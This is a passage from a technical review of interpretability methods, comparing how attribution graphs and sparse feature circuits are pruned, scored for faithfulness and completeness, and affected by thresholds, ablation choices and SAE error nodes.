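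The scores are also easy to misread because researchers apply them to different graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports them for unpruned graphs. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, are based on the features a user has grouped, so features outside the groups do not raise them, even if clearly labeled. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams they draw by hand, because these often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

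### Opposing effects

Taking absolute values in the first step discards whether an edge promotes or suppresses an output. L's shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from raw edges of 6, 3 and 1, or from 6, −3 and 1. In the second case, F2 suppresses the output and L's total input is 4 instead of 10, but every influence score stays the same.

Opposing routes do not cancel in the influence score either. In the second case, T contributes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to L through F1 (assuming F1's inputs are all positive) and −3 through F2. The net contribution is only 0.6, but T still has the highest influence in the graph. An indirect effect measures the net change in the output, so in a sparse feature circuit T's two routes would largely cancel and T might fall below the threshold. The influence score is better for finding components that take part in a computation, including those that push towards the wrong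 answer, but it can rank a node highly even if removing it would hardly change the output.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. Zeroing them would remove F2 from the ranking and raise F1's share of L's input to 6/7.

### Inactive features

An edge's weight in an attribution graph includes the source feature's activation as a factor, so a feature that is off on the prompt has no influence and never enters the ranking. The graph therefore cannot show that the model gave one answer because the feature for another answer stayed off.

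Sparse feature circuits built from pairs of sentences can include features that are inactive on the first input. For example, a detector of plural nouns may be off on "The teacher" and on for "The teachers". Its value changes between the two inputs, so it can have a large indirect effect on the first. When Marks and colleagues have only single sentences, they compare each node with zero. Circuits built this way leave out inactive features, because setting them to zero changes nothing.

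### Unexplored nodes

Some features drop out before pruning begins. Doubling the length of a prompt roughly doubles the number of active features and quadruples the size of the edge matrix. *circuit-tracer* therefore lets users limit how many feature nodes it traces backwards. The default is 7,500, which is also the limit in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A transcoder with 235 active features per token, the average for the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, would reach this limit after 32 tokens.

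For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a way to build the graph backwards from the output. They compute the inputs to the logits, pick the most influential nodes found so far, compute the inputs to those, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. Nodes they have not explored count as errors, so an error at the edge of the graph may be an ordinary feature whose inputs they did not compute. The search is greedy, so it can miss a feature that acts through many weak intermediate nodes, none of which ranks high enough to be explored.

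*circuit-tracer* also limits the outputs, using the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. By default it does not compare these tokens with one another, so a feature that makes "is" and "are" equally more likely can have a high influence. Users can instead trace the difference between two logits, which is closer to the metric Marks and colleagues use.

### Which nodes are exempt

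The node-pruning pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues exempts no type of node, but a working version must exempt at least the logits. Logits have no outgoing edges and therefore no influence of their own, so they would rank last and the rule would delete the output that the graph is supposed to explain.

The choice is less obvious for tokens and errors. Tokens with little influence are common in long prompts, and keeping them makes the graph larger but preserves the end points of its paths. If errors have to pass the same threshold as features, as they do in a sparse feature circuit, the graph shows the large errors and hides the small ones. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts attribution graphs to diffusion models, keeps all error nodes, but their edges still have to pass the edge threshold.

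What the rule keeps also depends on which nodes count towards the total. For a single logit, the influences of tokens and errors always add up to 1, because every backward walk ends at one of them. This is more than half of the total of 1.90 in the example. On a prompt that the transcoder reconstructs badly, error nodes can therefore make up much of the 80% that the rule keeps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* avoids this by ranking only features, with a default threshold of 0.95.

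### What happens to the pruned nodes

The two methods also treat pruned nodes differently when they evaluate a graph. The faithfulness test of Marks and colleagues mean-ablates the pruned nodes, which can also change the activations of the remaining ones. Attribution graphs are scored without running the model again, so the activations of the remaining nodes still include the effects of the pruned nodes, even though the pruned nodes count as unexplained.

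Suppose F2 adds 3 units to L on every sentence in a dataset. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, so leaving it out of a sparse feature circuit doesn't lower faithfulness. But leaving it out of the attribution graph lowers the replacement score from 0.66 to 0.36. Conversely, a pruned feature may have little influence on one prompt but vary a lot across the dataset. Replacing it with its average can then do more damage than its influence suggests. The same set of features can therefore score well on faithfulness and poorly on replacement, or the reverse, without either score being wrong.

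In a sparse feature circuit, the edge threshold T_E determines which arrows appear but does not affect the faithfulness score, because the faithfulness test ablates only nodes. In an attribution graph, the edge threshold can affect the scores, because an input removed from the graph is no longer explained.

### The thresholds in use

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% and 98% "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. Marks and colleagues chose 0.1 for a similar reason, and neither group based its thresholds on an estimate of which components belong to the real mechanism.

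Other researchers have mostly kept the same values or changed them slightly. *circuit-tracer* and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use 80% and 98%, while *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 80% and 95%. The same thresholds can remove very different shares of a graph. At 80% and 98%, *DifFRACT* reduces the number of nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10, compared with the factors of 10 and 500 that Ameisen and colleagues report. Part of the difference comes from keeping all the error nodes, and part may come from how widely influence is spread in each kind of graph.

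When nodes and edges have separate thresholds, it is not always clear which of two settings is stricter. Parekh (2026) points out in *CIRCUS* that 60% for nodes and 99% for edges keeps few nodes but many edges, while 90% and 95% does the opposite. Each graph can contain edges that the other lacks, so switching settings may remove part of the explanation and add something new.

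## Experiments that vary the pruning threshold

Researchers choose pruning thresholds by hand, so it matters how much a different choice would change the graph. Several groups have pruned the same graph at a range of thresholds and recorded its size and score each time. Small graphs often score well on average, but scores differ widely between prompts, and many edges that appear at one threshold are missing at another.

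### Verb agreement at different circuit sizes

Marks and colleagues varied the node threshold for four versions of the agreement task. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). The others add a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, as in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers selected the nodes on one set of sentences, measured faithfulness on another, and averaged the results over the four versions.

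| Model | Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the performance | Neurons needed to explain half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The comparison favours the feature circuits because each of their error nodes keeps a whole vector. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that it also favours bad dictionaries. A worse SAE leaves more information in its error node, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness. A low node count is therefore weak evidence that the features explain the behaviour.

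Destroying the behaviour takes far fewer nodes than reproducing it. When Marks and colleagues ablated nodes in the circuit and kept the rest of the model, removing only a few eliminated the preference for the right verb, even with every error left in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. This would make sense if the signal has to pass through a handful of features, because ablating them would block it, while keeping only them would leave out everything that feeds them.

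The circuits that Marks and colleagues show as diagrams come from the low end of the faithfulness curve. For agreement across a relative clause, the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M and the 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B both have a faithfulness of 0.21. If the full model's preference for the right verb were 4.0 and the fully ablated model's were 0.5, a circuit with this faithfulness would have a preference of about 1.2.

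This may still be consistent with the finding that about 100 nodes explain most of the performance in Pythia-70M, because that figure is an average over four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others. Some of the 86 nodes also belong to the early layers that the faithfulness test excludes, so they make the diagram larger without raising its score.

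The diagrams show two routes from the subject to the verb. Features that detect the subject's number promote the matching verb form directly, and features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the number to the clause's last word. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. This account is compatible with a faithfulness of 0.21, since the nodes with the largest effects may well be necessary. But most of the model's performance depends on nodes below the threshold, and the diagrams don't show what those nodes do.

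### An acronym at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published attribution graphs for one prompt at four node thresholds. The prompt introduces a made-up organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, and the model has to complete its acronym. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness | Completeness lost per 100 nodes removed since the previous row |
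|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Pruning removes the least influential nodes first, so each further node removed reduces completeness more than the last. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and hardly reduces completeness, while the last step removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness three times as much. The default of 0.8 does not stand out in these results. If anything, 0.9 looks like a better compromise on this prompt, although a graph with 137 nodes takes much longer to read than one with 55.

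This is a single short prompt, and pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers completeness by only 20%.

### Why 0.70 and 0.21 are not on the same scale

Completeness comes from a graph's edge weights alone, while faithfulness depends on what happens when researchers ablate the rest of the model. The acronym graph's completeness of 0.70 and the agreement circuit's faithfulness of 0.21 are therefore not evidence that the graph explains more than the circuit.

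The same completeness can occur with a faithfulness of about 0 or of 1, depending on whether researchers replace the sources outside the graph with zeros or with their averages. Suppose a feature is the only route to the answer, has a pre-activation of 2.0 and needs at least 1.5 to be active. The nodes kept in the graph supply 1.4, or 70% of its input. If researchers set all the other sources to zero, the feature switches off and the circuit's faithfulness is about 0. If they instead replace those sources with their averages, and the sources supply 0.6 on every prompt, the feature keeps its pre-activation of 2.0 and the faithfulness is 1.

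Completeness lies between 0 and 1, but faithfulness can fall outside that range. It can be negative if the circuit favors the wrong answer more strongly than the fully ablated model does, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that work against the right answer.

### What an average faithfulness hides

A replication of the agreement experiment on Gemma-2-2B measured faithfulness separately for each sentence, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It selected nodes with attribution patching instead of the slower integrated gradients. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but many sentences scored far below 0 or far above 1.

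Most of these outliers were sentences where the full model had almost no preference. When the full model and the fully ablated model both have a preference near zero, the denominator of the faithfulness formula is tiny, so a small change in the circuit's output produces a very large score.

One such sentence can raise the mean faithfulness considerably. In a made-up example, the full model has a preference of 4.4 on each of nine sentences, the circuit 2.4 and the fully ablated model 0.4, so the faithfulness is (2.4 − 0.4) / (4.4 − 0.4) = 0.5 each time. On a tenth sentence, the values are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4, so the faithfulness is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Including the tenth sentence raises the mean from 0.5 to 1.25.

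To remove the outliers, the replication kept only sentences on which the full model's preference was above 4. This left 16,433 of 50,538 sentences, about a third. The mean faithfulness of the same circuit fell from 0.833 to 0.526, and the means for circuits of other sizes also fell by around 0.3. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so hardly any sentences scored near the mean of 0.526.

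Removing outliers explains only part of the fall. The unstable scores came mostly from sentences with a preference between −1 and 1, but the filter also removed sentences with a preference between 1 and 4. The circuit may do better on that second group than on the sentences where the model is most confident.

The original experiment is also less prone to this problem, because Marks and colleagues average the preferences over all sentences before calculating a single ratio. In the example, this gives (2.28 − 0.4) / (4.01 − 0.4) ≈ 0.52, which is close to the ratio for a typical sentence. But a ratio of averages hides the split into two clusters as much as an average of ratios does. A circuit that recovers the full preference on half of the sentences and none of it on the others gets the same 0.5 as one that recovers half of the preference on every sentence.

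The reason for the split is unknown, but some sentences may depend on features whose average effect over the whole dataset is below the threshold.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether different examples of a task use the same nodes. They built a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. They then defined the task circuit as every node that appeared in at least a given share of these circuits. They did this for six tasks and five models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with MLP neurons.

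With the share set at 50%, a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in an example's circuit belonged to the task circuit, compared with 3.9% of the neurons. At 85%, the overlap averaged 60.8% for heads and MLP blocks and was practically zero for neurons. The smaller the units, the less an average circuit resembles the circuit for any one example. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features do not solve this problem.

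The shared neurons were important even though overlap was low. Ablating those that appeared in at least half of the examples lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating a random set of the same size. When the threshold was raised to 85% of examples, the difference fell to between 5 and 19 points because so few neurons were left. A researcher who saw only the results at 85% would conclude that the model has almost no shared mechanism for these tasks.

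### The effect of the ablation method

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on what researchers put in place of the nodes they remove. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that existing faithfulness measures are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* studies tasks in which the model predicts the output of Python code. The model needs features for "this is Python" on every prompt. A circuit can leave these features out under mean ablation, which keeps them at their usual value, but must include them under zero ablation. This is one reason circuits need more nodes under zero ablation to reach the same faithfulness.

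Mean ablation works best when every sentence follows the same template, because researchers can then take a separate average at each token position. Without a template, there is no obvious position to average over, so the Gemma 9B work treats zero ablation as the only option.

The choice of ablation method does not always affect the conclusions. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. But the choice can still shift the curve of faithfulness against size, so node counts from different experiments are comparable only if the ablation method is the same.

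### One percentage, different graph sizes

An 80% threshold sets the share of influence the graph keeps, but the number of nodes depends on how the influence is distributed. The graph keeps one node if a single feature holds 80% of the influence, and 80 nodes if 100 features hold equal shares.

*DifFRACT* has to deal with this within a single graph. It studies FLUX.1, an image generator that processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams, which exchange information only through attention. The method applies the 80% rule to each stream separately, so the number of nodes kept can differ between them, depending on how concentrated the influence is in each.

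Ranking all the nodes together would cause a different problem. Suppose the image features have a total influence of 9 and the text features 1. If every image feature ranks above every text feature, the image features alone reach the 80% limit, and the rule deletes the whole text stream. Separate rankings keep both streams in the graph, but the rule can then keep a text feature with much less influence than an image feature it removes.

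The order of merging and pruning also affects the graph's size. Unpruned graphs for image features have a median of 10,356 nodes, because the same feature appears separately at many positions in the image. *DifFRACT* merges these copies before pruning, which leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning then reduces the graph to roughly 400 nodes and 27,000 to 41,000 edges. Merging has already removed many nodes by then, which helps explain why the default thresholds remove a smaller share here than in language models. Merging can also hide effects, because a feature that promotes the target at one position and suppresses it at another may have a total effect close to zero.

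The attributions of an unpruned graph add up exactly to the value they explain. Pruning increased the average relative error of this sum by about 4 percentage points, so the nodes and edges it removed contributed little in total. Like the influence score, this error measures how well the graph adds up, not the effect of changing the model.

### Edges that survive a change of threshold

If the threshold is arbitrary, one response is to prune the same graph in many ways and trust only what survives every time. This is the idea behind CIRCUS, a method by Parekh. It prunes one attribution graph with B different pairs of node and edge thresholds. The stability of an edge e is the share of these settings that keep it:

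s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

The consensus circuit contains the edges that every setting keeps, which have a stability of 1. Parekh calls edges with a stability of at least 0.5 but below 1 "contingent" and treats them as possible alternative pathways. Edges below 0.5 count as noise. Pruning is fast compared with building the graph, so the procedure adds only about 5% to the running time.

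The settings must not be nested, meaning that no setting may keep everything a stricter one keeps plus a few more edges. Suppose a strict setting keeps edges a and b, a medium one keeps a, b and c, and a loose one keeps a, b, c and d. Only a and b are in all three, so the consensus is the strict graph, and the other two settings add nothing. If instead one setting keeps a, b and c and another keeps a, b and d, the consensus is still a and b, but neither setting produces it alone. To get non-nested settings, Parekh combines strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and lenient node thresholds with strict edge thresholds.

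The experiments used 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. With nine such crossed settings, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that at least one setting kept. On average, two settings shared about a third of their combined edges. The thresholds can therefore matter a lot, but these results probably overstate the difference between two ordinary choices, because Parekh chose the settings to give different results.

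The main score, influence retained, is the sum of the absolute edge weights in the consensus divided by the same sum for the whole graph.

| Model | Settings | Influence retained | Prompts on which the consensus equals a single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 nested | 0.817 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 crossed | 0.822 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 crossed | 0.808 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 nested | 0.886 | 20 of 20 |
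| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 crossed | 0.883 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 crossed | 0.892 | 0 of 20 |

In the nested rows, the consensus is the same as the strictest single setting, and it retains about as much influence as the consensus of the crossed settings. By this measure, combining settings does not produce a better circuit than using one strict setting. The best single setting beat the consensus on most prompts (44 of 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 14 of 20 for Llama-3.2-1B), but it could only be identified afterwards. The benefit of CIRCUS is that it shows which edges depend on the choice of threshold.

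With a larger grid of 25 settings, the consensus shrank to roughly 180 to 265 edges and retained about 73% of the influence. An edge can therefore belong to the core under one group of settings and drop out under a larger group.

Parekh also compared the consensus with two other sets of the same size, all drawn from the edges that at least one setting kept. With nine crossed settings on Gemma-2-2B, the consensus beat the most influential edges on 47 of 50 prompts and randomly chosen edges on 37. The second result is puzzling because a random fortieth of the edges should hold about a fortieth of their total weight, and so should almost never beat a set that retains 80%. The comparison presumably used a score other than influence retained as defined above. With five crossed settings, the consensus beat the random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts.

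### Does stability indicate a causal role?

Influence retained is a sum of edge weights, computed without running the model, so it is not a causal measure. It also doesn't show whether the edges connect. A set of edges could retain 80% of the weight without containing an unbroken path from the prompt to the answer.

Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. The pruning rule ranks edges by influence, so the most influential ones are bound to survive more often, and the result is little evidence about whether stable edges matter to the model.

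Parekh therefore also tested the consensus by activation patching on 20 prompts. The test replaces the consensus nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer, then measures how far the output shifts towards that answer. The consensus nodes shifted it by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that any setting kept. Nodes chosen to match the consensus in influence shifted it by only 1.6. This is good evidence that the consensus nodes causally affect the output.

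The result is weaker evidence that agreement between settings identifies the important nodes. In an appendix, Parekh reports a patching test with three settings, in which the consensus beat the matched nodes by 17.8. That is exactly the difference between 19.4 and 1.6, so both passages probably describe the same experiment. The appendix analysis used nested settings, for which the consensus is the strictest graph. If the two experiments are the same, the test shows that strict pruning finds important nodes, and the crossed settings remain untested.

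An individual edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating it. This analysis also used the three nested settings, so stability could take only three values and amounted to a coarse ranking by influence. More varied settings might give a higher correlation, but in these results a stability of 1 is weak evidence of how much the output would change without that edge.

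All the prompts were short and factual, covering capitals, arithmetic or trivia, and both models are small. On longer reasoning tasks, influence may spread over more paths, and fewer edges might survive every setting. CIRCUS also starts from a finished graph, so it cannot detect errors that the transcoder or the fixed attention patterns introduced before pruning.

### Other choices that change the circuit

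The choice of scoring method may matter more than the threshold. Li and Subramani scored the same models and tasks with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task shared only 23% of their combined nodes, while circuits for two different tasks, both scored with integrated gradients, shared 56%. Taking a consensus across thresholds would not reveal this disagreement, because every threshold is applied to the same scores.

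Edge scores also depend on the data sample. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the same dataset, again for circuits of whole model components. In two combinations of model and task, 9.1% and 6.5% of the edges had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others, so it was unclear whether those edges helped or hindered the model.

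Nikankin and colleagues then removed edges with unreliable scores and measured faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The filter helped on all six combinations of model and task when the aim was to find edges that improve performance, but results were mixed when the aim was to match the full model's behaviour as closely as possible. On a task where the model must name the right person in a sentence, the distance from perfect faithfulness fell from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2-2B. It rose from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5, so removing edges with unreliable scores can remove something the model uses.

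Nikankin and colleagues also tried choosing the edges jointly, using integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest possible total score. The usual method works backwards from the output and adds the highest-scoring edges one at a time. Integer programming produced much higher totals, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Used alone, it brought the circuits closer to the full model in three of the six combinations and took them further away in the other three. Maximizing the total score helps little if the scores do not reflect what each edge does inside the circuit.

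### Learning the selection instead of setting a threshold

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trains a mask instead of scoring each feature separately. The mask gives every feature a value between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept). Training adjusts all the values together so that the circuit's preference for the right answer matches the full model's, with a penalty for using more features. By the end of training, each feature is either kept or ablated.

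An example shows the advantage of choosing features together. Suppose an early feature has an effect of 1.0 on the output and acts through ten later features with an effect of 0.1 each. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the early feature but ablates all ten later ones, so its signal never reaches the output and the circuit recovers nothing. A mask is trained on what the whole circuit does, so training favors keeping enough of the later features to carry the signal or dropping the early one too.

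Thresholds can also fail when two features are redundant. If either feature is enough to produce the answer, ablating one alone changes nothing, so both score zero and a threshold removes both. A mask keeps at least one of them.

The experiments placed only four SAEs in Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and used no error nodes. At equal circuit size, the masks recovered more of the model's performance than integrated gradients on every task:

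- **Looking up a key in a Python dictionary.** The gap was large. Integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance.
- **Verb agreement across a relative clause.** The two methods were closer, but the masks still needed fewer features.
- **Naming the right person in a sentence.** Both methods needed many features, because each name has to pass through all four SAEs.

The smallest successful circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes. The setups differ too much to compare this directly with the 0.21 of the circuits that Marks and colleagues drew. The smaller circuit uses only four SAEs, so it leaves out everything the model does in the ten or so layers between them. It shows which information is present at those four points but not how the model computed it, and it has no edges.

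The setup may also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Without error nodes, all information has to pass through the selected features of every SAE, so a threshold that breaks the chain of features at any point loses the whole signal. The researchers suspect that this explains the gap, but they have demonstrated it only in a toy example.

High faithfulness is less impressive for a mask than for a threshold, because the mask is trained to achieve it. In principle, training could find features that produce the right answer even though the model does not normally rely on them. Two ablation results for verb agreement are evidence against this. Ablating the whole 55-feature circuit reduced the full model to chance, and ablating random groups of 14 of its features had similar effects on the circuit and on the full model. On the complement score, the mask and integrated gradients both came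 close to the ideal of 0, and integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better.

That small difference may reflect a known weakness of this kind of selection. A reader of the post compared the mask to lasso regression, a statistical method that tends to keep one variable from a group of related ones and drop the rest. A mask that keeps only one of two redundant features gives a small, faithful circuit but leaves out the backup, which matters if the goal is to find everything that contributes to a behaviour.

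Masks still require a choice of circuit size, because the strength of the penalty acts as the threshold. The researchers trained ten masks with different penalties, and the features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones. A fixed ranking would guarantee this overlap, but each mask could have found a different solution, so the agreement is evidence of a common core, at least for this training procedure and these data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses sparse regression to find dependencies among SAE features, because testing each feature by intervention requires too much computation.

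The most convincing result for the small circuits is a correct prediction of one of the model's mistakes. In the dictionary task, the model has to return a person's age if the name is a key in the dictionary and an error message if it is not. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, whether or not they are keys, which suggested that the model would make a mistake when the name was stored as a value. When the researchers swapped keys and values, so that looking up "Ethan" should have produced an error, Gemma 9B assigned a probability of 66% to the start of a number and only 8% to the error message.

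## Experiments that remove or restore error nodes

The circuits from Gemma 9B worked without any error nodes, but they used only four SAEs. When a circuit has SAEs at every layer, some error nodes usually pass the threshold, and removing them can destroy the behaviour. Error nodes have no labels to explain why. To find out what errors contribute, researchers have deleted them, restored features that depend on them, and compared the errors with random noise.

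### Three explanations

An error node may contain features that the dictionary has not learned. In that case, the graph is missing concepts, and a larger dictionary would turn part of the error into nodes that people can label.

An error node may contain unfinished versions of features that the dictionary has learned. A model can build up a feature gradually over several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. An SAE on a late layer could learn the finished feature while the SAEs on earlier layers miss the unfinished versions. A larger dictionary might not capture them either, because an unfinished feature need not correspond to any property of the text.

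Removing error nodes may also hurt performance because the SAE's reconstruction is unlike any activation the model produces on real text, and later layers handle it badly. In that case, the error node would matter only because it undoes the SAE's distortion, and the graph might not be missing anything the model computes.

Deleting an error node harms the output in all three cases, so the amount of harm does not show which explanation is right.

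### Removing errors in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues rescored their verb agreement circuits after removing all the error nodes, then after removing only those for attention and MLP outputs. Without the residual-stream errors, the model's performance collapsed, and even large circuits could not reach their earlier faithfulness. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

We would expect this difference from where the SAEs sit. An SAE for an MLP output replaces one contribution to the residual stream, whereas an SAE for the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position, as Gurnee (2024) points out in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. The losses can also build up from layer to layer. If each of six residual SAEs kept 90% of a signal, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, would be left after the sixth.

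In the complement test, however, ablating a few features eliminated the preference for the right verb, even with every error in place. The errors are therefore necessary for good performance, but they do not contain a complete copy of the mechanism that could produce the right verb without those features. This result is compatible with all three explanations, since missing features, unfinished features and corrections could all be useless without the features they work with.

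Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes account for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggest using this share to measure SAE quality. A better SAE could have learned more features or introduced less distortion, so this observation does not distinguish between the two explanations either.

### Restoring features in Gemma-2-2B

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an AI Safety Camp project, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the effect of the errors goes. They used the sentences with relative clauses, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after removing those on which the model had no clear preference.

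Kutsyk and colleagues began with the circuit diagram that Marks and colleagues had published for Gemma-2-2B. The error nodes with the largest effects are in the residual stream at the last token, "hate". Attention brings the subject's number to this position at about layer 16, and a feature for plural subjects appears at layer 18, after a long series of error nodes. Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that these errors are unfinished versions of the plural-subject feature.

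If that is all the errors do, the model should not need them once the finished feature has its normal value. The test had three steps:

1. Mean-ablate the residual errors at the last token in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness falls to 0.13.
2. Choose the most important features in a range of layers and set them back to the values they had before the ablation.
3. Measure faithfulness again.

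Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. A faithfulness of 0.8 corresponds to recovering about 77% of what the ablation had removed. Restoring a single feature was not enough, and restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

The result shows that much of the errors' effect passes through a small group of about 25 features just after the subject's number arrives. The several-layers explanation predicts this pattern, but with a single feature.

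But the other explanations predict this result too. If the errors contain an unlearned feature that activates the 25 known ones, restoring those 25 would repair the behaviour in the same way. It would also do so if removing the errors distorts the activations so badly that the next MLPs fail to compute the 25 features. Some of the restored features also presumably represent the subject's number directly, so restoring them gives the model most of the information it needs to choose the verb. The experiment identifies where the errors act but provides little evidence about what they contain.

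Faithfulness also stayed below 1. Some of the errors' effect may bypass the restored features and reach the output through later errors or through features outside the group.

Restoring features worked better when Kutsyk and colleagues set the errors to zero instead of to their averages, and nobody has explained why. With 100 restored features, faithfulness reached 1.0 for layers 16 to 19. They had expected the opposite, because zero is further than the average from the errors' normal values. The result is weak evidence against a simple version of the distortion explanation, in which the damage grows as the activations become less normal.

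### Which errors matter most

Kutsyk and colleagues then ablated the errors in one block of neighbouring layers at a time. Ablating small blocks before layer 10 had mild effects, with faithfulness staying between 0.8 and 1. Ablating blocks of eight layers lowered faithfulness much more, to about 0.3 in the critical range of layers 11 to 18.

It is hard to say whether this is a lot. For comparison, Kutsyk and colleagues ablated groups of features in the same layers. In the early and middle layers, ablating errors did more damage than ablating features, even when the features had a larger total estimated effect. But the comparison is uneven, because each error node is a whole vector. They say a proper baseline would be error nodes composed of known features, which they did not have. Models can also compensate for ablated components, so errors that look unimportant when ablated in small blocks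 may matter when a larger block is missing.

The critical range is also hard to reconcile with the original guess, because layers 11 to 15 come before the layer where, according to the diagram, attention moves the subject's number to the last token. Errors in those layers either carry number information that arrived earlier by a route missing from the diagram, or contain something else that later layers need.

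Only one error node, at layer 24, has a negative effect. Setting it to its value on the other sentence makes the model worse at choosing the verb for that sentence. Yet two features with strong positive effects feed into it. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to fit every error node, even in this circuit.

Kutsyk and colleagues doubt that the errors are just unlearned features, because about twelve SAEs in a row would have to miss the same one. They consider this unlikely because verb agreement is very common in text. But SAEs at different layers can miss the same features, which weakens this argument. In GPT-2 Small, the best predictor Gurnee found of whether a reconstruction was unusually damaging at one layer was whether reconstructions of the same token were unusually damaging at other layers.

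The paper also considers whether the errors contain older, redundant versions of a mechanism that the model now performs with its main features. Ablating the errors seems to do too much damage for this to be true, since losing a backup should be fairly harmless while the main mechanism still works.

A more direct test would use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once. If one crosscoder feature covered both the errors in the middle layers and the plural-subject feature at layer 18, that would be good evidence for a feature built up over several layers. Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train one, but many of its features never became active and they abandoned the attempt. Even a successful crosscoder might not settle the question, because Anthropic, which introduced the method, warns that a feature may look as if it forms gradually when one layer produces it and the next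 amplifies it.

### Could the errors just keep activations normal?

A commenter on the post raised the distortion explanation. Later layers were trained on real activations, so a reconstruction without its error may fall outside the range they can handle, and they then fail to compute the plural-subject features. The error would then help only by keeping the activation within that range.

The reply was that this sounded plausible but did not explain one result. Replacing an error node with its value from the sentence with the other subject pushes the model towards the other verb. A correction that kept the activation normal but carried no information about the subject would not do this. The reader agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, and added that both explanations could be partly true.

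The reply shows that the errors contain information about the subject, but this information could come from a feature already in the dictionary. Suppose a plural feature has a true value of 1.0 on "girls" and 0 on "girl", and the SAE shrinks active features by 0.2. On "girls" the SAE reconstructs the feature as 0.8, so the error contains 0.2 of the plural direction, while on "girl" the error contains none. Swapping the two errors would push the model towards the other verb, even though the dictionary has the right feature and the SAE only makes it too weak.

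The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use a design that is less prone to shrinkage but doesn't eliminate it. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from this family of SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations. Comparing the directions of the important errors with those of known number features would show how much of the errors' effect comes from shrinkage.

Hua's post also tests more generally what errors contain, using linear probes trained on statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". The probes had to recover simple facts about each statement, such as whether it was true, and combinations of these facts. At first, probes trained on the SAE error did slightly better than probes trained on the full activation, which suggested that the error holds combinations the dictionary leaves out. With a better training method, the full activation gave the best results.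 The probes show that the error contains readable information about the text, but not that this information is unique to the error or that the model uses it. When Hua added a probe's direction to the activations to change the model's answer, the direction from the error worked less well.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

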